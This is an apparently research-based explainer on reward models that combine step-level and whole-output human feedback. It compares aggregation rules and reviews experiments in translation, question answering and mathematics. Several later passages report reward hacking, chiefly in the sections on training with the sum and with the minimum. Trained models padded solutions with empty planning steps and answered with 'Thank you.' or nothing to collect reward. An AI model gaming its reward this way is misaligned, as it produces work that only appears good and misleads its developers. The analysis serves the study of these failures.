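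Noisy choices also limit how accurate a reward model can appear. If a rater picks their usual favourite with probability p each time, two choices match with probability p² + (1 − p)², which is 68% when p is 0.8. If Wu's workers were that consistent, a reward model that always predicted their usual favourite would match only 80% of their individual choices. The preference model's 57.2% is still poor compared with 80%, but less so than compared with 100%.

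The preference model's 57.2% isn't comparable with the completeness model's 70.9%, because the preference model predicted human choices and the completeness model predicted a program's rankings. The program matched each part of a worker's corrected answer to the most similar sentence in the passages, did the same for four new answers, and ranked these by how well their matched sentences overlapped with those of the corrected answer. Because a program applies its rule the same way every time, its labels are easier to predict than human choices. A fair test would compare how well the preference model and the weighted sum of the other three models' scores predict the same held-out human choices.

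### The same judgment, delivered earlier

Wu and colleagues also trained a model to continue text without becoming toxic, and here the step rewards contained no new judgments at all. Both versions of the reward came from Perspective, an automatic classifier trained on human labels, which scores text from 0 (harmless) to 1 (toxic). One version scored the finished text y and gave the model a reward of 1 − P(y). The other rescored the text after every sentence and rewarded the model for any fall in toxicity. Over n sentences, those rewards add up to

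$$\sum_{j=1}^{n}\big[P(y_1 \dots y_{j-1}) - P(y_1 \dots y_j)\big] = P(\varnothing) - P(y)$$

Here P(∅) is the score before the model has written anything. In the sum of sentence rewards, each intermediate score is added once and subtracted once, so it cancels. Suppose the score starts at 0.05 and then goes to 0.10, 0.60 and 0.55. The sentence rewards are −0.05, −0.50 and +0.05, which add up to −0.50. The whole-text reward is 0.45, which is higher by 1 − P(∅) = 0.95. This difference is the same for every continuation of the prompt, so both versions rank all continuations identically if later rewards are not discounted.

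Sentence rewards reduced toxicity much more than whole-text rewards. The most toxic of four continuations scored 0.081 on average with sentence rewards, 0.130 with whole-text rewards, and 0.192 before training. Since both rewards contain the same judgment in total, credit assignment explains the difference. Sentence rewards immediately indicated to the training algorithm which sentence had raised the score.

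The team tuned the two runs separately, and the drift penalty ended up three times as strong for the whole-text reward. They found that a stronger penalty makes text more fluent but also more toxic, so this difference may explain some of the gap in toxicity. It doesn't explain why the model with sentence rewards also wrote more fluent text.

Credit assignment could also have produced some of the gain in question answering, because the model trained on feedback about parts of the answer received rewards throughout it, while the model trained on preferences received one reward at the end. Training a third model on the same weighted sum, given as a single reward at the end, would have shown how much of the gain came from better judgments and how much from better timing of the rewards.

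### Keeping or discarding the location of errors

An experiment on translation comes closer to this missing comparison, because every method started from the same human judgments. *Learning from others' mistakes* (Zhang, Dadkhahi and colleagues, 2024) used about 59,000 translations in which professionals had marked each error and its severity. One method lowered the probability of the marked words, trained normally on the text before the first error, and ignored the rest. The other methods used the marks only to rate each translation as a whole. All the trained models also learned from human reference translations. The table shows scores from MetricX, an automatic measure for which lower is better.

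| How training used the error marks | English to German | Chinese to English |
|---|---|---|
| No training on them | 4.20 | 4.94 |
| Summed the penalties and preferred the translation with the lower total | 3.56 | 4.06 |
| Penalised the whole translation if it had any error | 3.16 | 3.99 |
| Imitated only error-free translations | 2.95 | 4.00 |
| Penalised the marked words | 2.88 | 3.97 |

In German, using the location of errors worked clearly better than using the summed penalties. But discarding every flawed translation worked almost as well as using the locations, and in Chinese to English the last three methods were very close. The choice of training method therefore mattered about as much as the location of the errors. People did not judge the final translations, and MetricX was trained on some of the same error marks, but using the located marks also scored highest on a second automatic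 measure in both languages.

Much of the gain in German came from ignoring the text after the first error. In a version without the reference translations, this step alone improved the score from 3.33 to 2.94, but it made no difference in Chinese to English. The choice of what to do after the first mistake, which raters of mathematics also face, can therefore matter in ordinary text too.

An earlier experiment found that the location of errors within single sentences mattered very little. In *Correct Me If You Can* (Kreutzer, Berger and Riezler, 2020), ten people, mostly translation students, marked the wrong words in some machine translations and corrected others. Training on about 1,000 marked sentences raised BLEU, a measure of overlap with reference translations, from 23.9 to 24.6. Replacing each sentence's marks with the share of words marked still gave 24.5. Locating an error helps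 less in one sentence than in a long answer.

Raters seldom agreed on their marks. Krippendorff's alpha, calculated from the share of words each rater marked in a sentence, was only 0.20. Training on real marks still produced a significantly better model than training on random ones, which gave a BLEU score of 24.1. Feedback with low agreement can therefore still be useful for training, provided that some of it is right and the errors aren't all in the same direction.

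### Using the marks to rewrite the answer

Correcting a translation gives a model more information than marking its errors, but in Kreutzer and colleagues' experiment, correcting took about five times as long. Correcting also raised annotator reliability, measured by alpha, to 0.54. A developer can avoid most of the extra time by having people mark the errors and a language model correct them.

*Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (CH-Wang, Svegliato and colleagues, 2025) tested feedback on individual passages in long answers to difficult questions about reviews, news, encyclopedia articles and research papers. Annotators saw two answers from Llama 3.1 8B, a small language model. They highlighted passages they liked or disliked, ticked reasons such as "It's too wordy", and then chose the better answer. The same model rewrote the answer, fixing one disliked passage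 at a time from left to right, which produced a chain of versions, each supposedly better than the one before.

The team trained models on different pairs from this material. Four people then compared the models' answers to 40 new questions. The table shows the results as Elo ratings, which are rescaled Bradley-Terry scores. A 100-point lead means an expected win rate of 64%.

| Training data | Elo from people | Elo from an automatic judge |
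|---|---|---|
| None | 1383 | 1355 |
| Final rewrites, imitated | 1377 | 1353 |
| Human choices between two answers | 1465 | 1376 |
| Original and version with the first fault fixed | 1525 | 1435 |
| Original and final rewrite | 1612 | 1617 |
| Each version and the next, with no more pairs than the other methods | 1620 | 1602 |
| Each version and the next, all 1,303 pairs | 1634 | 1629 |

The best model beat the one trained on human choices by 169 points, which implies a win rate of 73%. The size of this lead is very uncertain in the human comparisons (95% confidence interval: 4 to 247 points), but the lead was also clear under the automatic judge. Annotators made their choices after marking both answers, which may have improved the choices. Looking for errors first seemed to have that effect in Hosking and colleagues' experiment.

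Marking passages and choosing took 455 seconds per pair of answers, only 9% longer than choosing alone. CH-Wang and colleagues weigh this extra time against a rise in Elo from 1612 to 1634, which understates the benefit of the marks because both models used rewrites based on them. The 22-point difference, which was not statistically significant, reflects only the use of the intermediate versions. The model that needed no marks had an Elo of 1465.

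The 169-point gain combines the effects of marking and rewriting. Language models can often improve a draft without being told what is wrong with it, so the experiment doesn't show how much the marks added. Measuring that would have required a model trained on rewrites that Llama made without seeing any marks. Training a model to imitate the rewritten answers didn't help, so the benefit came from contrasting better and worse versions.

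These marks would also be hard to add up. Annotators agreed moderately on their choices, with a kappa of 0.47, but hardly at all on the exact passages and reasons. CH-Wang and colleagues point out that nobody had asked annotators to mark every fault, so one annotator might well accept another's marks. The marks are therefore useful as suggestions for a rewrite, but an answer's summed score would depend on how many faults its annotator happened to mention.

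### Why small edits teach so much

When one answer is a lightly edited version of the other, a choice between them does show which part decided it, because only a few words differ. Xu, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning Large Language Models via Fine-grained Supervision*, used this to train a reward model that scores every token. They define the reward of an answer with T tokens as the mean of its token rewards and put it into the Bradley-Terry formula. If the original and the edited answer are equally long, and unchanged tokens keep the same reward, then

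$$R(\text{edited}) - R(\text{original}) = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t \in \text{changed}} \big(r_t^{\text{edited}} - r_t^{\text{original}}\big)$$

When raters compare an answer with an edited version of it, all the credit for their preference goes to the changed words. If an answer lists the most abundant elements in the Earth's crust as oxygen, silicon and iron, and the edit replaces "iron" with "aluminum", the reward model learns to score that one word differently. A holistic judgment between two nearly identical texts therefore works much like a step rating. This assumes that the unchanged words are equally good in both versions, which is only approximately true, because a sentence that was correct before an edit may not fit the new text.

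Training on edited pairs improved answers far more than adding token rewards did. The standard method's answers beat those of a reference system 46.5% of the time. Training on edited pairs with one reward per answer raised this to 51.2%, and adding token rewards raised it to 51.6%. Each figure has a margin of error of 1.8 points, so the token rewards may not have improved quality, although they halved the time needed for reinforcement learning.

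The paper's abstract describes annotators who edit the responses, but in the experiment Claude 2 made the edits and Claude also judged the results. The gain is therefore not evidence that people rate parts well. It does support the suspicion that rewriting alone can produce large gains, since no human marks guided the edits. However, Claude 2 was much stronger than the model being trained, while CH-Wang and colleagues had Llama revise its own answers.

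*RLHF-V* (2023) uses human corrections to try to stop models that process images and text from making up details. It scores a response as a weighted combination of its segments, with more weight on the segments that people corrected. The reasoning is that a correction shows what a person objected to, while a segment may be left unchanged only because nobody had a reason to edit it.

### When the separate ratings are about the wrong things

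*Beyond Thumbs Up/Down* (Collins, Kim and colleagues, 2024) compares reward models for generated images. It uses about 5,000 images, each with nine ratings from people, on a scale of 1 to 4, of how well the image suited a request. One model learned to predict the average rating directly. Others first predicted up to twelve attributes, such as whether the image was distorted or showed the right objects, and then combined these using fitted weights. The direct model predicted people's ratings of new images better than the models that used the more detailed feedback.

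The team then used each kind of reward model to select the best of a set of newly generated images. For 194 pairs on which the models clearly disagreed, people preferred the direct model's choice 25.6% of the time and the attribute model's choice 24.9% of the time, and were unsure about the rest. Neither model had an advantage in this test, although the direct model had one earlier.

This isn't a fair test of human part ratings, because AI models supplied all the attribute labels and only the overall ratings came from people. The attributes also describe the image as a whole, not regions of it. The poor result could be due to errors in the automatic labels or to attributes that don't match what people care about.

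A second experiment with an artificial target supports the latter explanation. The team defined a "good" image by a fixed rule based on whether it was photorealistic, visually compelling and chaotic. A reward model that learned those three attributes did better than one trained only on the final verdict. Adding other attributes helped little, and a model that learned only the wrong attributes did much worse. In the earlier error formula, choosing the wrong parts widens the gap between the combined ratings and true quality, and more careful rating can't close that gap.

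Asking about many attributes also takes more of raters' time. In the side-by-side comparisons, people took 53 seconds to choose the better image overall and 186 seconds to compare the images on all eight attributes, with each attribute taking between 13 and 56 seconds. Asking which image was funnier produced almost no information, because people were unsure 98.6% of the time. A developer could run a small pilot and drop any question that raters can't answer or that is unrelated to their overall choices.

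### Collecting both kinds of feedback

Several projects from 2026 combine overall choices with feedback on specific faults. In *PrivacyAlign* (2026), which concerns AI agents that handle personal information, annotators choose between two responses. They also record whether each response leaks something sensitive or omits something the task requires, and describe what was leaked or omitted. The omission label covers a fault that can't be assigned to any sentence in the response, and the overall choice lets annotators weigh a small leak against a serious omission without a fixed formula.

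Written reasons can also help a reward model learn from choices. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) trains models that write a critique of two responses before picking one. Models rewarded both for the right pick and for writing a critique similar to a person's did consistently better on held-out data than models rewarded only for the right pick. The human critiques helped even though people can be wrong about why they like something, as Nisbett and Wilson's students showed.

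Human step labels are also used to train coding agents, which write and run software over many steps. *The Verification Horizon* (2026) describes training on positive, neutral and negative labels derived from people's feedback on each step of an agent's behaviour. The method trains the agent to avoid negative steps instead of only giving them less weight.

In other projects, people do only part of the rating. For *SpatialFlow-GRPO* (2026), a method for training image editors, experts draw boxes around the edited regions, Gemini 3 Pro scores each region, and people audit the results. Locating an edit is easier than judging it, so this division saves expert time. But the reward model also learns any errors by Gemini that the audit misses.

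## Inferring step values from judgments of the whole

A developer can get step scores without asking anyone to rate individual steps. Raters judge whole outputs. The reward model scores each step, a rule combines the scores, and training adjusts the model until the combined scores match the raters' judgments. Christiano and colleagues used this method to score the moments of a video clip.

Suppose raters give 5 points to an answer that states the dose and recommends fluids, 4 to one that states the dose and lists warning signs, and 3 to one that recommends fluids and lists warning signs. If each rating is the sum of the points for the answer's two parts, the dose must be worth 3 points, the fluids 2 and the warning signs 1. But if the dose and the fluids always appeared together, the ratings would show only that the pair is worth 5 points.

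Real answers rarely share a sentence word for word, so a reward model has to generalise from similar sentences. Uesato's team saw this in mathematics, where a model trained only on final answers came to track human labels for individual steps.

### How many labels the inference needs

Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, asked whether labels for whole outputs are statistically harder to learn from than labels for steps. In their main analysis, a system makes n recorded attempts at a task with H steps. Every step has a true reward, but the learner sees only each attempt's total. It picks the step rewards that best reproduce the totals, then uses them to predict how much reward a new system would earn. Up to a constant, the error of that prediction is at most

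$$H^{3/2}\sqrt{\frac{C\,\log(|\mathcal{R}|/\delta)}{n}}$$

Here |𝓡| is the number of candidate reward functions and δ is the chance that the guarantee fails. C measures coverage as the largest ratio between how often the new system takes an action in a given situation and how often the recorded attempts did. Learning from step labels also requires good coverage, so Jia, Rakhlin and Xie conclude that whole-output labels are no harder to learn from, apart from factors that grow as a power of H. Going from one step to ten multiplies the number of labels in the guarantee by 1,000, although far fewer may be needed in practice.

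Surprisingly, C compares single steps. If a new system is twice as likely as the old one to make the right choice at each of ten steps, it is 1,024 times as likely to make all ten, but C can still be 2. This works even though errors in the inferred values can cancel. An early step could be a point too high and a later one a point too low, and the total would still fit. But if many different beginnings lead to the same situation, and many different endings follow it, some attempts will contain one error without the other, and the inferred values will not fit their totals.

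Text doesn't have this structure. When a language model writes token by token, its state is everything written so far, so different beginnings never lead to the same state. Jia, Rakhlin and Xie acknowledge that C then becomes about as large as the ratio for whole outputs. The guarantee is therefore weak for language models, although step labels have the same coverage problem.

The guarantee also applies to totals, and individual step values can be much less accurate. *PAWS* (2026), which trains robots from choices between segments of behaviour, found that updating the robot on whole segments worked substantially better than updating it on the inferred value of each step. The benefit was largest with little data, when the step values were noisiest.

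Learning step values from choices between outputs takes more data than learning them from numerical totals. If total rewards range from 0 to V, the error bound is larger by a factor of Ve<sup>2V</sup>. Widening the range from 2 points to 3 multiplies the bound by 11, and the number of choices needed for the same guarantee by more than 120. When one output is far better, nearly everyone chooses it, so it is hard to tell from the choices how much better it is.

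### Where whole-output labels fall far behind

A follow-up by Chen, Jia and colleagues (2025), *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning*, studied systems that must explore to find good behaviour. Totals remain nearly as good as step rewards if a modest range of data can cover everything the system might do. But the paper also gives a two-step problem in which the rewards depend on d unknown numbers. Known algorithms get within ε of the best result after about d²/ε² attempts with step rewards, while any algorithm with only totals needs a number of attempts that grows exponentially with d.

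Long tasks create a different problem. Emadi (2026), in *The Critical Horizon*, models a process in which each step preserves at most a fraction η of the information about earlier steps. With n labels and a signal of strength Δ², a learner can evaluate steps up to about this far from the end:

$$\frac{\ln(n\Delta^2)}{\ln(1/\eta)}$$

With 10,000 labels, a signal strength of 0.2 and η = 0.85, this is 47 steps. Ten times as many labels would add only 14 more. Emadi points out that the guarantee from Jia, Rakhlin and Xie doesn't help here, because coverage gets exponentially worse as the process gets longer.

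This limit applies to labels that depend only on the end result, such as an answer check or the final inspection of a computer chip. A person who reads a whole solution can see an early mistake directly, so a holistic judgment can include information about early steps that an answer check does not.

### Totals and yes-or-no verdicts

Du, Winnicki and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Segment Feedback*, studied feedback that falls between rating every step and rating only the whole. They divided each attempt into m equal segments, gave the learner feedback on each segment, and measured how much reward it lost while learning.

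With yes-or-no feedback, using more segments greatly reduced lost reward. The bound on that loss contains the factor e<sup>Hr/2m</sup>, where H is the number of steps, r is the largest possible reward for a step, and m is the number of segments. Du and colleagues proved that no algorithm can avoid an exponential factor of nearly this size. In their simulations, which used 100 steps and r = 0.5, the factor is about 72 billion for one verdict on the whole attempt and 3.5 for verdicts on 20 segments. The simulated losses also rose sharply as the number of segments fell from 20 to 1.

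This happens because the curve that turns rewards into verdicts is nearly flat at high rewards. If two outputs are worth 10 and 9 points, their chances of a "yes" are 99.995% and 99.988%, so a rater would almost never tell them apart. If each output is split into ten segments of equal value, the chance of a "yes" for each segment is 73% for the better output and 71% for the other. The ten segment verdicts together carry about 270 times as much information about the difference as one verdict on the whole output. Asking raters to choose between two similar outputs avoids most of this problem, because the curve is steepest when the difference between their scores is near zero.

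When the feedback was the numerical total for each segment, the number of segments hardly mattered. More segments give the learner more numbers, but this is cancelled out because each number covers less of the attempt. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Segment Reward Feedback under Linear Function Approximation*, found the same pattern in a model that handles far more possible situations. Equal segments gave the best guarantee, and adapting the boundaries to the content brought little benefit. But their model leaves out how hard a segment is for a person to judge, and some segments, such as half a sentence, would be difficult to rate.

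The result for totals also assumes away much of the question about human raters. Du and colleagues give each step independent, zero-mean noise and treat the noise in a total as the sum of the noise in its steps, so one rating of a ten-step output is exactly as noisy as ten step ratings added together. In the earlier notation, they set S = s√k, with no biases and no correlation between errors.

People may not judge behaviour by its total reward. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) cites a 2022 study by Knox and colleagues, who modelled people's choices between short stretches of behaviour. How far each stretch fell short of the best possible behaviour predicted the choices better than its total reward did. For example, people might prefer a driver who handles a traffic jam perfectly to one who drives carelessly on an empty road, even though the careless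 driver gets further. *Search-Based Credit Assignment for Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) replaces the plain sum with a weighted one, on the grounds that people judge by a few salient moments.

### Sentence scores from choices between responses

*Sentence-level Reward Model can Generalize Better for Aligning LLM from Human Preference* (Qiu, Li and colleagues, 2025) also uses a weighted sum of sentence scores. Its reward model gives the response a running score after every sentence, and each sentence's score is the change in that running score. If the running score starts at 0 and goes to 1, 3 and 2, the sentences score 1, 2 and −1.

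Simply adding these scores would be pointless. The intermediate scores would cancel, as they did in Wu's toxicity experiment, and leave an ordinary reward model that scores only the whole response. Qiu and colleagues therefore have the model learn a weight w<sub>i</sub> for each sentence:

$$r(x,y) = \sum_{i} w_i\,\big[r(x, c_1 \dots c_i) - r(x, c_1 \dots c_{i-1})\big]$$

Here c<sub>i</sub> is the i-th sentence. Its weight is larger when the model's representation of the response up to that point matches its representation of the full response. With weights of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5, the example scores 0.2 + 0.6 − 0.5 = 0.3. Training uses the Bradley-Terry formula to fit these totals to choices between responses.

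On a benchmark of 2,985 response pairs, this model was 2.7% more accurate than an ordinary reward model trained on the same data. Qiu and colleagues then trained language models with different rewards and had another AI system, DeepSeek-V3, compare their answers to 805 prompts. The table shows how often the model trained with sentence scores won.

| Reward used to train the opponent | Win rate | Win rate adjusted for length |
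|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reward model, one score per response | 58.5% | 51.4% |
| Reward model that scores every token | 53.4% | 62.8% |
| Same sentence scores, combined into one reward at the end | 55.8% | 53.4% |
| Ordinary reward model, applied after each sentence | 76.5% | 59.5% |

With 805 prompts, the margin of error is about 3.5 points, so the lead over the ordinary reward model is no longer clear after the adjustment for length. The last row suggests that an ordinary reward model, which has learned to judge complete responses, scores unfinished ones unreliably, so a developer can't just use its scores for individual sentences.

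The evidence for the learned weights is mixed. A version that just averaged the running scores did worse than the ordinary reward model in one test. In another, without a special marker at the end of each sentence, the averaging version beat the ordinary model 57.6% of the time. The training labels came from AI feedback, and nobody compared the sentence scores with human ratings of the same sentences, so better responses don't prove that the model credited the right sentences.

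### Finding the weakest link

In mathematics, one false step is enough to make a solution wrong. Jia, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *The Weakest Link Tells It All*, built this into the combination rule. Their model estimates p<sub>t</sub>, the probability that a solution contains an error by the end of step t, and combines the estimates as follows:

$$\hat{p} = \sum_{t} w_t\,p_t, \qquad w_t = \frac{e^{p_t/\alpha}}{\sum_j e^{p_j/\alpha}}$$

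The combined probability gives more weight to steps with a high probability of error, and α controls how much more. For step estimates of 0.1, 0.1, 0.9 and 0.9, the combined probability is 0.89 with α = 0.2 and 0.65 with α = 1. It approaches the maximum, 0.9, as α shrinks and the mean, 0.5, as α grows. The model is trained so that the combined probability predicts whether the final answer is wrong.

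Using the maximum itself failed because the model could fit every label with its estimate for the last step alone, which already covers the whole solution. It learned to put the probability of error near zero at every earlier step and raise it sharply at the end. The softer rule gives every step some weight, which makes the model less likely to learn this shortcut.

The model can locate errors because sound beginnings occur in both successful and failed solutions. If it attributes a failure to "let x be the number of apples", it will wrongly predict failure for many successful solutions that begin the same way. Jia, Fang and colleagues prove that, for a small enough α, the best possible fit recovers the true labels, provided that sound beginnings don't appear too disproportionately in failed solutions. They don't prove that training will find this fit.

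With a 7-billion-parameter model and labels from final answers, the method scored 40.2 on ProcessBench, the test of finding first mistakes. The best of the other methods trained without human step labels in the same study scored 38.1. Zhang and colleagues reported a much higher score, 56.5, for a model of the same size trained on PRM800K's human step labels. On the olympiad problems from Omni-MATH, the method located the mistake in only 11.3% of flawed solutions.

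A closer comparison used 30,000 solutions from PRM800K, half of them flawed. Jia, Fang and colleagues labelled a solution wrong if people had found an error in it, and discarded the error's location. A model trained on these labels scored 64.3, close to one trained on the full step labels. On a dataset covering 14 subjects, the gap was also modest, at 46.0 against 49.5. The weakest-link rule can therefore recover much of the information in the discarded locations. But both tests derived their whole-solution labels from step labels, so they don't show how well the method would work with people's holistic judgments.

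### Scattered errors and shared biases

Jia, Fang and colleagues also tested the effect of wrong labels by replacing up to 20% of the correct solutions with flawed ones still labeled "correct".

| Share of correct solutions replaced | ProcessBench score |
|---|---|
| 0% | 64.3 |
| 5% | 62.4 |
| 10% | 62.4 |
| 15% | 62.8 |
| 20% | 62.0 |

The small loss doesn't show that the method can withstand biased raters. At the highest noise level, 3,000 flawed solutions had the wrong label and 15,000 others still had the right one. If the 3,000 contained the usual mixture of mistakes, the labels for most kinds of mistake would have been right far more often than wrong. Suppose instead that all 3,000 divided by x without checking that x wasn't zero, and that raters never noticed this mistake. The share of wrong labels would be the same, but no label would penalise the mistake, and the model would learn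 to accept it.

Biases in how people judge whole outputs, such as trust in a confident tone, are of this shared kind. Suppose raters add b points for every confident sentence, and let a<sub>i</sub> be 1 if sentence i is confident and 0 if it isn't. The rating of the whole output is then

$$\sum_i \big(t_i + b\,a_i\big)$$

where t<sub>i</sub> is the sentence's true value. A model that gives each sentence the value t<sub>i</sub> + ba<sub>i</sub> fits these ratings perfectly, and more ratings only make it more certain of the wrong values.

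Inferred step values can at least make a bias easier to see. If a reward model gives high scores to sentences that merely repeat earlier ones, a developer can notice this and investigate. But the developer can't tell from ratings of whole outputs whether the repetition helped readers, and needs other evidence to find out.

### When step ratings still add information

Step ratings can correct a shared bias only if they make people check something they would otherwise overlook, such as a dose. If a doctor rates the sentence about the dose by its tone, the step rating has the same bias as the holistic one.

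Rare errors are also hard to learn from ratings of whole answers. Suppose one answer in 1,000 contains a dangerous dose, and people who judge whole answers notice 30% of these errors. Among 10,000 rated answers, only about three would lose points for the dose, and training could assign the penalty to other sentences in those answers. A developer could instead search for sentences that state a dose and have doctors check only those.

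Step ratings can also distinguish between parts that nearly always occur together, such as the dose and the fluids in the opening example. They are useful for long tasks too, if the only other label is the end result. A developer may not need ratings for every step. Emadi shows that if each step loses the same share of information, it is best to space a limited number of checks evenly.

A developer who infers all the step values still needs some human step labels to test them. Jia, Fang and colleagues tried 20 values of α and kept the one that best matched the human labels on ProcessBench's competition problems, because labels for whole solutions couldn't show which value located errors best.

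## Sums, products and minimums, and what training does to them

Several rules for combining step scores do about equally well at picking the best of a set of finished outputs, whether the scores come from people or from a reward model. The choice of rule matters much more when a developer trains a model to raise the score, because the model learns to produce whatever raises it most easily.

### What each rule assumes

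Suppose a process reward model estimates the probability that each sentence in the two fever answers is correct. The sentence with the wrong dose, which is not the last in answer A, gets 0.05, and every other sentence in both answers gets 0.95.

| Rule | Answer A | Answer B | What the rule assumes about quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 5.75 | 2.85 | Each sound part adds value and can make up for a bad one |
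| Mean | 0.82 | 0.95 | The typical part matters, and length doesn't |
| Product | 0.04 | 0.86 | Every part has to be right |
| Geometric mean (k-th root of the product) | 0.62 | 0.95 | Bad parts matter most, and length doesn't |
| Minimum | 0.05 | 0.95 | Only the worst part matters |
| Last step | 0.95 | 0.95 | The last score already reflects everything before it |

Only the sum ranks the dangerous answer higher, but the other rules have weaknesses too. The mean dilutes a serious error in a long answer. If A had 40 sentences, its mean would be 0.93, almost as high as B's. The product penalises long answers, since 20 steps that each score 0.95 multiply to only 0.36.

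The minimum depends on a single score, so it is sensitive to noise. If 10 steps are equally good and their ratings have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 1 point, the lowest rating is on average 1.5 points too low. With 20 steps it is 1.9 points too low, so the minimum also favours outputs with fewer steps.

A small change to the formula can reverse the ranking. *MM-PRM* (2025) lists both the sum of log-probabilities, log p, and the sum of log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)). The first is the logarithm of the product, and it ranks B higher because even a good step adds at most zero. The second ranks A higher again, by 14.7 to 8.8, because each sentence that scores 0.95 adds 2.9.

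A developer can also fit the weights to judgments of whole outputs, as in the weakest-link model, but the weights then reproduce any bias in those judgments.

The right rule for combining step ratings depends on the task. A proof fails if one step is false, so the minimum or the product suits it. A sum works better for a list of warning signs for a sick newborn, because each correct sign improves the list. Medical advice often needs both, because the dose must be right and the answer should cover everything the parent needs to know.

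### Choosing among finished outputs

Zheng (2026), in *StrictPRMBench*, applied different rules to the same step scores to pick one of 32 solutions for each of 500 grade-school and 500 competition problems. The product and the geometric mean picked different solutions to 121 of the grade-school problems and 216 of the competition problems. Yet each rule got 447 grade-school answers right, and on the competition problems the product got 372 right and the geometric mean 369. Often both solutions had the right answer.

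Other comparisons also found small differences. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* found the last step's score marginally better than the product. In *The Bidirectional Process Reward Model* (2025), the mean did slightly better than the minimum, but the researchers still chose the minimum because one error invalidates a proof. The geometric mean was best or nearly best in *Grounding the Score* (2026), which tested models that reason about images.

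The meaning of the step scores matters more. Zhang and colleagues found that the product and the minimum worked better for reward models trained on human labels, while the last step worked better for those trained on automatic labels from continuations. Continuation labels estimate the chance of reaching the right final answer, so one mistake lowers the score of every later step. If that chance falls to 0.2 and stays there for eight steps, the product contains 0.2<sup>8</sup>, or about 0.000003, which penalises the same mistake eight times.

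Zheng also deleted one step from a solution, scored the shortened version and substituted it for another candidate. This changed the top-ranked solution more often under the product than under the geometric mean, by 9.6 percentage points on average across seven reward models. Every factor in the product is below 1, so removing a step tends to raise the product even if the argument needs that step. But with one of the stronger reward models, the difference was only one or two points, which chance could explain.

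### What happens when a model trains on the sum

A flaw in a scoring rule does little harm if none of the candidates is affected by it. Eight ordinary solutions to a problem are unlikely to include one with 50 pointless but correct steps, so a sum may rank them well. During training, however, the model tries many outputs and becomes more likely to repeat whatever scored highly. If a pointless step scores 0.9, the model can gain 45 points by writing 50 of them. *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning* (2024) reported that models repeated unnecessary steps to collect more reward.

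In *Stop Summation*, Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025) examined how the sum causes such failures. They trained a process reward model on the human step labels in PRM800K. The model was good by the standards of the time, scoring 57.5 on ProcessBench, slightly more than Zhang and colleagues' model trained on the same labels. They then used its scores to train language models to solve math problems.

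In standard reinforcement learning, the value of a step is the expected sum of its own reward and all later rewards:

$$Q(s_t, a_t) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{i \ge t} \gamma^{\,i-t}\, r_i\Big]$$

a<sub>t</sub> is step t, s<sub>t</sub> is the problem and all the earlier steps, and r<sub>i</sub> is the reward model's score for step i. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, reduces the weight of distant rewards. Leaving aside some adjustments, training makes steps with positive values more likely and steps with negative values less likely. The table shows one of Cheng and colleagues' training examples, a wrong nine-step solution, for γ = 1.

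| Step | Content | Score | Value under the sum | Value under the minimum-based rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Planning | 0.97 | 2.54 | −0.14 |
| 2 | Planning | 0.75 | 1.57 | −0.19 |
| 3 | Planning | 0.99 | 0.82 | −0.23 |
| 4 | Solving | 0.90 | −0.17 | −0.27 |
| 5 | Solving, first mistake | −0.53 | −1.07 | −0.32 |
| 6 | Solving | 0.70 | −0.54 | −0.21 |
| 7 | Solving | −0.70 | −1.24 | −0.25 |
| 8 | Solving | −0.22 | −0.54 | −0.08 |
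| 9 | Solving | −0.32 | −0.32 | −0.05 |

The reward model correctly gave the first mistake a negative score. But when the step scores are summed, training on this failed solution makes the three planning steps more likely and all the solving steps less likely. The model being trained therefore learned to plan without solving anything. One model, when asked to calculate a sum of three trigonometric terms, wrote seven steps with headings such as "Combine Results to Compute the Final Value" without calculating anything.

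This failure would occur even if the labels were perfect. PRM800K's raters judged whether a step was correct and reasonable, and a sensible plan is both. Planning steps would therefore get high scores, and summing those scores would reward a model for writing more planning steps.

### The collapse and the minimum-based replacement

Cheng and colleagues date the collapse to training step 25. Their online notes, *Logs of PURE*, describe drastic changes in every measure at step 30. By step 80, the model's average benchmark score had dropped to about 30, below its pre-training-run score of 39.5. By step 300, the model was solving almost no training problems, although its reward from the step scores had risen.

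Their replacement, called PURE, values a step by the lowest score from that step onwards. If w is the worst step of an n-step solution, the value of step t is

$$G_t = \begin{cases} \min(r_t, \dots, r_n) & \text{if } t \le w \\ 0 & \text{if } t > w \end{cases}$$

In practice, the team used a softer version of the minimum that multiplies each score by a weight, with larger weights for lower scores. In the last column of the previous table, every step of the failed solution becomes less likely, and the first mistake has the most negative value. Extra steps also can't raise a minimum, so padding a solution no longer increases its reward.

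The next table combines results from the paper and the logs for one model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B. Scores are averages over five mathematics benchmarks.

| Training reward | Average score |
|---|---|
| No further training | 39.5 |
| Answer checks only | 48.3 |
| Sum of step scores | About 30 at step 80 |
| Sum of step scores, plus 800 answer checks | About 30 at step 80 |
| Sum of step scores, plus 8,000 answer checks | 51.2 |
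| Minimum of step scores | 49.3 |
| Minimum of step scores, plus 800 answer checks | 53.3 |
| Minimum of step scores, plus 8,000 answer checks | 50.9 |

The minimum was clearly better than the sum when the model had few or no answer checks. With answer checks for all 8,000 problems, the two rules did about equally well. A sum of step scores can therefore be a usable training reward if another signal reliably penalises wrong answers.

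The smaller differences are less certain. The five scores listed for the model trained only on the minimum average 48.3, not the reported 49.3, which would put it level with the model trained on answer checks alone. Most of the 53.3 model's advantage comes from one 40-question benchmark. On one benchmark, models trained with step scores needed only about 30% as many training steps to reach the same accuracy as models trained without them.

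The minimum also doesn't correct the reward model's mistakes. At training step 270, the model trained only on the minimum began to exploit those mistakes, and Cheng and colleagues saw this in every experiment that used only step scores. The models learned to answer with "Thank you." or nothing. The reward model gave these empty steps high scores because it scores each step without access to later ones. The minimum for a one-step answer is that step's score, so using the minimum stopped padding but still rewarded answers with almost no content.

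### Limiting what a total can reward

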